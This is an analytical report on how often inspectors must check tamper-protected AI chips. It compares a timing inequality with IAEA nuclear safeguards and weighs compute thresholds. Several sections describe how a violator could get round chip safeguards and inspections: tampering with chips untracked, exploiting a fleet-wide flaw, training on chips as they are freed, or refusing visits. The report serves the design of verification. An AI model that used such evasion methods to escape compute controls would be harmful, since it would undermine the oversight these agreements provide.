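# How often governed AI chips must be inspected: time to tamper, inspection intervals and the compute breakout window

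## The times an inspection schedule has to fit together

Several proposals for governing AI would put safeguards on the chips that train AI models and have inspectors check them for tampering. An owner who defeats the safeguards on enough chips can start a forbidden training run, and inspectors can't stop the run if they discover the tampering after it has ended. How often inspectors must visit therefore depends on how long the tampering and the training take, and on how long it takes to shut down the chips once the tampering is discovered.

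### Chips, training and safeguards

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work a neural network involves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a training run as a workload, often spread over many chips, that uses large quantities of data to train a model for some task. The chips pass data through the model, measure its errors, slightly adjust its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and repeat. The finished weights are a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Large runs occupy many chips for weeks. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators to train its Llama 3 model, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a 54-day period of that training.

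Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. The total is the same whether a thousand chips do the work slowly or ten thousand do it quickly, which makes it convenient for rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a US executive order that required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also reports that the compute used in the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. An inspection scheme needs a similar figure, called its threshold compute, which is the amount of illicit training, in FLOP, that the inspectors are there to prevent.

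A governed chip is an accelerator with an on-chip safeguard, which is hardware or firmware (a device's built-in low-level code) on or around the chip that enforces a rule or logs activity. The safeguard includes its physical protection. A safeguard that logs activity might meter arithmetic operations, energy use or the data passing between chips, and sign the totals so that an auditor can trust them. One that enforces a rule might limit how many chips can join one cluster, or require a licence for each set amount of work and slow or stop a chip without a valid one. FlexHEG, a design proposed by Petrie and Aarne, has a small processor that checks the rules and an enclosure that protects it.

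Inspectors at an AI data centre can examine the safeguard itself, checking whether the meter, the licence check and the enclosure are intact. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they would find no physical trace distinguishing a forbidden computation from a permitted one. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, inspectors can measure uranium enrichment.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive protection

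Tamper-evident protection leaves marks of an attack but does not stop it. O'Gara and colleagues define it as protection that lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply. Tamper-responsive protection, which they call "tamper-respondent", reacts to the attack, for instance by erasing keys the chip needs to start or by destroying part of the chip. They reserve "tamper-proof", a much stronger term, for measures that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat.

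An inspection schedule depends heavily on whether the chips are tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. Someone who breaks the seal on a tamper-evident chip can use it at full speed until an inspector sees the damage, so the seal gives no protection without inspections. A tamper-responsive chip should disable itself before it can do any illicit work, so the date of the next inspection hardly matters while that response works. Once an attacker has learned to bypass the response, the chip is no more secure than a tamper-evident one, and it is less secure if the bypass leaves no mark.

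### One timeline

Suppose the owner of a large data centre decides to cheat. Preparation time is how long the owner's engineers take to learn how to defeat the safeguard, which involves taking chips apart and ruining some of them. Fleet tampering time is how long they then take to apply the method, chip by chip, in the inspected data centre until they have enough chips for a large training run. The two together make up the time to tamper. The compute breakout window runs from the start of training until the training reaches the threshold compute.

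The detection delay runs from the first tampering with an inspected chip to a confirmed finding. During that time, inspectors arrive, find a broken seal and send off the evidence, and someone confirms it. The response lag runs from the confirmed finding until the illicit training stops, and includes the time a government or agency takes to act.

Start the clock when the engineers open the first inspected chip, and write F for fleet tampering time, B for the breakout window, D for the detection delay and R for the response lag. The fleet is ready at time F and the run reaches the threshold at F + B. The finding is firm at D and the training stops at D + R. The inspections work if

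D + R < F + B

Preparation time doesn't add to the time inspectors have to detect tampering. Inspectors can't find work done on chips they don't inspect, so another year of it delays the whole timeline by a year without changing the time between the later steps. If a safeguard takes thirteen months to defeat, twelve in a laboratory and one on the fleet, inspectors have only the one month plus the breakout window, and counting all thirteen months would overstate their time by a year.

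Cheats could plausibly find uninspected chips to prepare on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. They focus on whole data centres hidden outside the control regime, but preparation needs far fewer chips. The owner might even take them from the inspected fleet, since Petrie and Aarne expect some cheats to tamper with only a few devices, which they could plausibly report as "lost". Engineers can also start before an agreement comes into force. It is therefore prudent to count preparation time as zero unless inspectors account for every chip of the type, including broken and missing ones, and would recognise the experiments if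 they saw them.

The detection delay depends mostly on the inspection interval, the time between successive inspections of the same site or fleet. Tampering that begins the day before a visit faces inspectors the next day. Tampering that begins the day after a visit has almost the whole interval to itself. If the starting dates were random, the average wait would be half an interval, but the owner picks the date and knows when the inspectors left. The schedule has to survive the worst case, in which the detection delay equals the full interval I plus the time C that it takes to confirm a finding. Putting this into the condition gives the longest interval that still works:

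I < F + B − C − R

This assumes that inspectors check the tampered chip on their first visit after the tampering and see the mark. Each visit on which they miss it adds another full interval to the delay.

### An example in round numbers

Suppose tampering with the fleet takes 30 days and the breakout window lasts 60, so the run reaches the threshold on day 90. If confirming a finding takes 10 days and stopping the run takes another 20, the interval between inspections must be shorter than 30 + 60 − 10 − 20 = 60 days. In both schedules below, the tampering starts just after an inspection.

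| Event | Visits every 90 days | Visits every 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| First inspected chip opened | day 0 | day 0 |
| Fleet ready, training starts | day 30 | day 30 |
| Inspectors arrive | day 90 | day 45 |
| Finding confirmed | day 100 | day 55 |
| Training stops | day 120 | day 75 |
| Run would reach the threshold | day 90 | day 90 |

If a forbidden 60-day training run starts right after an inspection, quarterly inspections would not catch it until a month after it ends. Inspections every 45 days would catch it 15 days before it ends, but the owner would already have the weights of a model with three quarters of the forbidden training.

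Those 15 days are also less secure than they look, because the sum F + B assumes that training starts only after the last chip has been freed. An owner could instead start using each chip as soon as the engineers have freed it. At a steady rate of tampering, the fleet would have done the equivalent of 15 full days of training by day 30, and the run would reach the threshold on day 75, the day it stops. Training software that keeps adding new chips is awkward to run, so not every cheat would gain the full 15 days. Still, a cautious planner counts only half of the fleet tampering time. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that found a flaw in the safeguard's logic might develop a way to exploit it across its entire fleet. Fleet tampering time would then fall to nearly zero, and the longest workable interval in the example would drop from 60 days to 30.

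### Where the condition comes from

People who guard buildings have worked with the same inequality for decades. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) described a method from Sandia Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, for estimating whether a protection system can respond in time to interrupt an intruder. The method combined detection, assessment, communications, delay and response time, and ran on a programmable pocket calculator.

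A later Sandia team, Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), call physical security "fundamentally a race" in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*. They do not count time spent on a barrier as delay until the intruder is detected, because before then the intruder can in theory take as long as desired over each step. For the same reason, the timing condition excludes preparation on hidden chips. They also describe a critical detection point, the last moment at which an alarm still brings the guards in time. In a training example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, thieves need 130 seconds to get in and out and guards need 50 seconds to respond, so the alarm has to come within the first 80 seconds. With the threshold at day 90 and a response lag of 20 days, the critical detection point for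 the fleet in the table above is day 70, and a finding that inspectors confirm after that comes too late to stop the run.

In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau applied the idea to computer networks and called it time-based security. His formula is P > D + R, where P is the time a protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. His example is a jeweller's window, which holds for no time. The alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, so the shop is exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner has to work out how much thieves can carry off in that time.

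Unlike breaking the jeweller's window, breaking a chip's safeguard does not by itself cause the harm, because the training run must still accumulate the threshold compute. A fleet's protection time is therefore F + B, so a slow training run gives inspectors time even if the safeguard fails immediately. The common claim that training runs of several months give inspectors enough time relies on this. It may hold for a particular fleet and threshold, but it concerns only B, and the condition has three other terms.

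A burglar alarm goes off within a second of a window breaking, but a broken seal goes unnoticed until an inspector visits. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) builds a mathematical model on Schwartau's three times and looks for real values in a public database of computer breaches. In 150 malware and hacking incidents with an exact discovery time, victims took 198 days on average to notice the attack, and they noticed only about a third of the attacks within 60 days. Only five records gave an exact time for the thieves to get the data out, ranging from two days to two months. From these, Farhang and Grossklags drew the very preliminary conclusion that theft is faster than discovery. Five records are weak evidence, and none of the data concerns chips or scheduled inspections, but the findings do suggest that an inspection scheme has to arrange for a short detection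 delay.

### What the proposals ask of inspectors

Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence is enough for verification, where the aim is to ensure that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. They see a use for it where inspectors can reach the accelerators and "misuse does not need to be prevented immediately". For guarantees about future use they want tamper response, since an owner who no longer minds getting caught can break every seal openly. Inspectors would then detect the tampering immediately, but the response lag must still be shorter than F + B. CNAS similarly holds that tamper evidence could suffice where "occasional physical inspections" are possible, and that further hardening would make inspections less necessary. The timing condition determines how often those inspections must take place. Tamper-proof devices are also much harder to build, according to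 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), so early schemes would probably depend on tamper evidence and inspections.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Other proposals supplement inspections with measures that shorten the detection delay or the response lag. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds tamper-proof cameras, which could cut the detection delay from a full inspection interval to days or hours, and remote deactivation of chips, which would cut the response lag. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal would prompt an investigation before the next inspection is due.

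*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues for going further, to real-time monitoring and ideally prevention, partly because the relationship between training compute and performance is unpredictable. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* concludes that this would make it difficult to set inspections at an appropriate cadence. B is only as accurate as the estimate of how much compute a dangerous model requires. If half the assumed compute turns out to be enough, the 60-day window in the example shrinks to 30 days, and the longest workable interval also falls from 60 days to 30, even though the chips, seals and inspectors have not changed.

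## How nuclear inspectors derive intervals from breakout times

Since 1962, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent inspectors to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It bases the time between visits on how long a state would need to make a bomb. This method closely resembles the timing condition for chips, except that it allows no time for anyone to respond.

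### From an amount of material to a schedule

The method starts with the amount of nuclear material worth detecting, called a significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as roughly how much material someone would need before inspectors could no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the variant of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and it counts as highly enriched once enrichment raises that share to 20%. Both amounts include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. A chip inspection scheme would use threshold compute in the same way.

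The second step is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process (perhaps on substitute materials), and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. It assumes this because inspectors cannot rule it out. In the terms used here for chips, the IAEA sets preparation time to zero. It also leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb, which makes the estimate even more cautious.

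The agency derives the detection time from the conversion time. The detection time is the longest that may pass between a diversion (the removal of material from its declared use) and its discovery. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary states that the two times should roughly match and sets three targets, called timeliness detection goals, for different categories of material. The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times but no longer lists the goals, so the last column below comes from the 2001 edition.

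| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh fuel, oxides, scrap and other mixtures | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in fuel that has been in a reactor | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
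| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goal determines how often inspectors visit. A store of separated plutonium needs a check about once a month, and a pond of spent reactor fuel about once every three months. But the standard agreement between the IAEA and a state allows at most one routine inspection a year where holdings are very small. It also requires the agency to make its inspections as few and as short as it can while keeping them effective. The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although it may make some routine visits unannounced.

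### Working out a breakout time

The conversion time for highly enriched uranium starts once a state has the material. If a state has only less enriched uranium and an enrichment plant, analysts estimate the breakout time, which is how long the plant would need to produce one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, enriched to about 90%. Breakout time depends on how much uranium the state holds, how enriched that uranium is, and how fast the plant's centrifuges work. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate its heavier and lighter atoms. Analysts measure their output in separative work units (SWU).

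Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes a description by Marvin Miller of MIT of a small centrifuge plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. It would cover about 500 square metres and could make 25 kg of 90% uranium in a year. Suppose such a plant starts with uranium at 60% and discards waste at 0.3%. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the plant has to make P = 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kg of product. Because no uranium-235 disappears along the way, the amount of feed is

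F = P × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.6 − 0.003) = 41.7 kg

and the remaining 14 kg or so, W, is waste. (F here is feed, not fleet tampering time.) The separative work is

P × V(0.9) + W × V(0.003) − F × V(0.6), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is a standard function that assigns a value to uranium at each level of enrichment. The three terms add up to 48.8 + 80.6 − 3.4 = 126 SWU. The plant performs 13.7 SWU a day, so it needs about nine days. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, with the same plant and waste.

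| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 391 days |
| 5% | 530 kg | 1,540 SWU | 113 days |
| 20% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 37 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 9 days |

Most of the effort goes into the early stages, when the plant has to remove several tonnes of unwanted uranium. About 70% of the work towards a bomb is done by the time uranium is enriched to 5%, about 90% by 20%, and nearly 98% by 60%. A state that builds up a highly enriched stock has therefore done most of the work for a breakout in advance.

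The times are approximate. A real plant would lose some time rearranging its centrifuges, though according to Miller it would reach full production within hours of such a change. A state with uranium to spare could finish sooner by wasting more of it. If the plant that starts with 60% enriched uranium discarded waste at 20% enrichment instead of 0.3%, it would use 49 kg of uranium and finish in under five days.

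### Iran's breakout time and the loss of access

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium, from an estimated two or three months to at least a year. Iran agreed to enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type and to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. At roughly 0.9 SWU a year per machine, the formula above gives a breakout time of about 350 days, because the small stock saves some work but most of the material has to come from natural uranium.

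The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, and in July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks. Breakout time fell partly because Iran had more and better centrifuges. Judging by the table, much of the rest of the fall came from the higher enrichment of its uranium stock.

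The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That is about ten significant quantities at 42 kg each. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the same day, and the United States joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. The agency can no longer verify the size of the stock or the capacity of the plants, which are both needed to calculate a breakout time.

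Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

Promises of access have not been kept so far. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that inspections would resume under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran. By then a second war, which began on 28 February, had hit nuclear sites again. Grossi was still asking for access at the UN Security Council in October, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening to attack. *Iran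 tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) adds that the Bushehr nuclear power plant was the only Iranian facility inspectors had visited since the June 2025 war. Six days after that report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

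Uranium enriched to 60% falls in the category with a one-month goal, and the agency has now gone 17 months without checking it. If the inspected party can refuse a visit or a war can prevent one, the detection delay D in the timing condition has no upper limit, whatever the inspection interval. The 2001 IAEA glossary lists denial of access as a possible anomaly, alongside broken seals and missing material. A chip agreement could go further and treat a refused visit as a confirmed finding, so that the response begins on the day of the refusal. Otherwise, an owner who has tampered with a fleet of chips would be better off refusing the visit than letting inspectors see the seals.

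### Goals longer than the times they guard against

The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but its goal is to detect missing metal within a month. Inspectors on a monthly schedule could therefore arrive three weeks too late. Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, called the mismatch "puzzling". He checked the 7-to-10-day estimate against the Hiroshima bomb and calculated that Los Alamos made the bomb's last uranium components in nine days or less, so he accepted the estimate and objected to the one-month goal.

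Cochran's second objection, which matters more for chips, was that even a detection time of 7 to 10 days would leave no time to stop the state. Agency staff would not yet have finished their report to the IAEA's board, and the board would still have to report to the Security Council. In the timing condition, these delays are covered by the response lag, R, and the time needed to confirm a finding, C. The IAEA's rule sets detection time equal to conversion time, which leaves no time for either. Applied to the data centre in the earlier example, the rule would give an inspection interval of 90 days, the time that tampering and training take together. On that quarterly schedule, the forbidden run finished a month before anyone could stop it.

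Actual inspections have been less frequent than the goals require. Cochran blames limited resources and resistance from member states. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, found that the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals. Between 1987 and 2010, the number of significant quantities under its supervision grew fivefold while inspection days stayed about the same. The agency's performance has also become harder to judge. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank (FDD 2017), the agency's guidelines still set minimum timeliness goals, but its annual safeguards report for 2015 gave no figures on whether inspectors had met them.

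The IAEA accepted goals that are too long on its own figures partly because nobody meant them as guarantees. The advisory group that proposed the numbers in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA adopted them on that basis. Its members also disagreed about the purpose of early detection and, according to *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989), about how much timeliness inspections needed. Many member states were putting more weight on assurance that nothing had gone missing than on deterring cheating through the risk of early detection.

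A full inventory of a large plant that processes nuclear material takes about a week, including preparation and equipment cleaning. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) therefore consider weekly inventories impractical, even though they could in principle detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity of plutonium.

The IAEA allows longer goals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. Its technical argument is that the short conversion times assume a state already has a hidden place to process stolen material, whereas this state would first have to build one. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that this is safe, because it relies on the agency being able to find every hidden plant in a country and on nobody shipping the material to a second country for processing.

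The same argument could apply to a chip agreement, but only with good evidence. If inspectors could account for every chip of a given type, they might reasonably count some preparation time and visit less often. They seem far from being able to do so, since hundreds of thousands of advanced chips or more have no known owner, according to the estimate in the previous section.

### How far the method carries over to chips

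Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used the history of nuclear inspections to assess whether mechanisms built into chips could support similar checks on AI training rules. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing users' secrets. Baker also recommends that they start with a limited inspection system and the legal authority to expand it, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres below or near what states accept for nuclear inspections, though the figure depends on how often inspectors must visit.

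Baker's review of the record is encouraging about declared sites and less so about hidden ones. The strongest system of each type had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious cheating, though the sample is small and would not include undiscovered violations. An earlier system, which concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting the country. Roberts writes that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA appeared to meet its timeliness goals on paper but detected the violation only in North Korea. Likewise, a well-chosen interval for inspecting known data centres would not help detect violations at data centres that inspectors don't know about.

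Some of the method transfers easily to chips. The IAEA checks material more often the closer it is to being usable in a bomb. Inspectors under a chip agreement could likewise visit a large cluster that might finish a forbidden run in a month more often than a small one that would need a year. Chips are also easier to count than much nuclear material. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Kuperman and colleagues calculate that at a large plant separating plutonium from spent fuel, inspectors relying on material accounts could be 95% sure of noticing a loss only once it reached 246 kg, or about 30 bombs' worth. Each chip is a single object with a serial number, so inspectors can count chips without this kind of measurement error. A state could still hide missing chips by borrowing others from another site during a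 visit, a concealment method the IAEA lists for nuclear material. The agency counters it by inspecting several sites at or near the same time, which would work for chips as well.

The analogy is weaker for what the inspectors are protecting, because fissile material is a stock and compute is a flow. If 25 kg of uranium-235 disappears from a store, it still exists, and a government that finds it in time can take it back. A chip that did a forbidden calculation last week holds no used FLOP that anyone could weigh or confiscate. Inspecting chips is therefore more like counting centrifuges than weighing plutonium, since inspectors can only count the chips, check the seals and work out how much training the fleet could have done since their last visit.

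Iran spent years accumulating enriched uranium, and its breakout time shrank from about a year to a week or two. The owner of a chip fleet can't stockpile unused computing time, which makes the chip inspectors' job easier in one way. But a trained model can serve as a stockpile. An owner who illicitly continues training a permitted model may need much less forbidden compute to reach a dangerous capability, just as a plant that starts with uranium enriched to 5% needs less separative work. Model weights are also harder to recover than nuclear material, because a government that seizes one copy may miss others. This weakens any case for accepting late detection, since nuclear material may still be recoverable after a late finding.

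Nuclear inspectors have a second source of evidence. Enrichment plants tend to release tiny particles of uranium, and since the mid-1990s the IAEA has sampled surfaces to check whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level it declared. The particles can reveal a violation even after the enriched uranium itself is gone. Data centres offer no equivalent, so inspectors who miss a broken seal are far less likely to detect the violation another way.

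Nuclear planners also work from a more stable threshold. The IAEA listed the same significant quantities in 2001 and 2022, and the physics behind them has not changed, although the NRDC has argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. A cut that large could shorten the estimated conversion times. Threshold compute is much less settled, because it depends on which models are dangerous and how efficiently developers can train them. The same uncertainty affects a 2026 proposal to define an AI pause by its breakout time.

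## Deciding how much illicit training is too much

Inspectors need a figure for threshold compute before they can work out a breakout window, just as the IAEA needs its figure of 8 kg for plutonium. Published figures run from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, but most of them serve other purposes. A legal threshold usually determines which developers must report to a regulator, and a developer who crosses it by accident can report late. But if inspectors use a figure that is ten times too high, they will overestimate the breakout window tenfold and may inspect too late.

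### Figures in law and in draft agreements

The 10^26 reporting threshold comes from a 2023 US executive order, which *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt superintelligence development, proposed stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025).

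| Training compute | Rule | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order | The developer reports to the government |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The developer notifies the European Commission, assesses risks and reports incidents |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on training |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |

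Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, EU regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and says that lawmakers saw compute as one reasonable approximation of capability. The figure is a rough marker of the frontier when the law took effect, not an estimate of how much training a particular kind of harm requires. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that a model above the line lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Commission must also amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

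MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. It chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because it did not expect models below that level to be dangerous with the algorithms of mid-2025. The limit is slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP, and leaves some room for algorithms to improve. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100 chips about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that amount by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also let the authority see how capable medium-sized models are becoming.

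The 10^23 FLOP limit applies to further training of models that already exist. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had openly released the weights of many of them. An agreement can't stop people from using those weights, but it could stop them from making large changes to the models.

Other proposals are much more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the four that give figures would ban training at thresholds ranging from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP. A fleet that could reach the lowest threshold in a day would need almost three years to reach the highest. The two proposals with a ban at 10^27 FLOP would also require licences starting at 10^25 FLOP, so an inspector under either would still have to decide which threshold to base inspections on.

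### Starting from an existing model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict large amounts of text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. A violator who already has the weights of a capable model can skip pretraining.

The second stage can make a large difference by itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

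| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four and still scored below o1.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. On this scale, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier. The paper's estimates also imply that a developer who stuck to one training recipe would need about 80 times as much compute for a gain of that size, although the estimates for the three model families studied range from 40 to 480 times. This evidence suggests that a threshold based on training from scratch would be far too high for a violator who starts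 with a good model. However, it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI spent on o3's post-training, and similar losses don't prove that the models came from the same pretraining run.

For this reason, inspectors working under MIRI's draft should use 10^23 FLOP as their threshold compute, even though the ban is at 10^24. If the 60-day breakout window in the earlier example were the time to reach 10^24, the same chips would reach 10^23 in six days, and the longest workable interval between inspections would drop from 60 days to 6. The draft also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is a weakness at the lower threshold. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only ten weeks to reach 10^23.

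The EU also has a rule for further training, but it is unsuitable for inspections. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the systemic-risk class. That is 33 times MIRI's limit. The Commission set the threshold high so that most businesses could adapt models without extra paperwork.

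Two other factors could make the violator's task easier. MIRI's reasoning focuses on openly released weights, but a state might also have access to its own companies' unreleased models, so inspectors should assume that the violator starts from the strongest of these. The violator could also use an existing model to generate training data on untampered chips, since MIRI's draft allows people to keep running current models. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data towards a model's total, but an inspection scheme that counts only compute on tampered chips would miss it.

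### How better algorithms lower the figure

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training. Ho and colleagues estimate how fast this happens by relating a model's capability score S to its training compute X:

S = k × ln(X) + b

The term k measures how much compute alone raises the score. Models of different sizes within a generation of Meta's Llama family share the same training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Across three generations, k averages 0.168. The term b stands for the quality of the methods. Among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

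The range around that estimate is wide, from no reduction to a factor of 50, mostly because the three generations give different values of k. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, and got a factor of 9. MIRI's draft and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) both use an older estimate, a factor of 3. The next table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

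| Yearly reduction | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3×10^23 | 1.1×10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7×10^23 | 2.8×10^22 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1×10^23 | 1.2×10^22 | 13 months |
| 50 times | 2×10^22 | 4×10^20 | 7 months |

MIRI's figures are probably already out of date. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 6 a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves about what 10^25 would have achieved in August 2025. MIRI expected some of this decline, and its draft would restrict research on algorithms to slow it, but those restrictions can't begin before an agreement does. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

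Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress benefits small training runs less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with its own measurements, which suggest that the gain at around 10^16 FLOP could be only 20-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which one technique saves a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and three quarters in a run of 10^25. If this pattern holds, a threshold like 10^23 FLOP may become outdated more slowly than one like 10^26. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this and assumed the same rate of progress at every scale.

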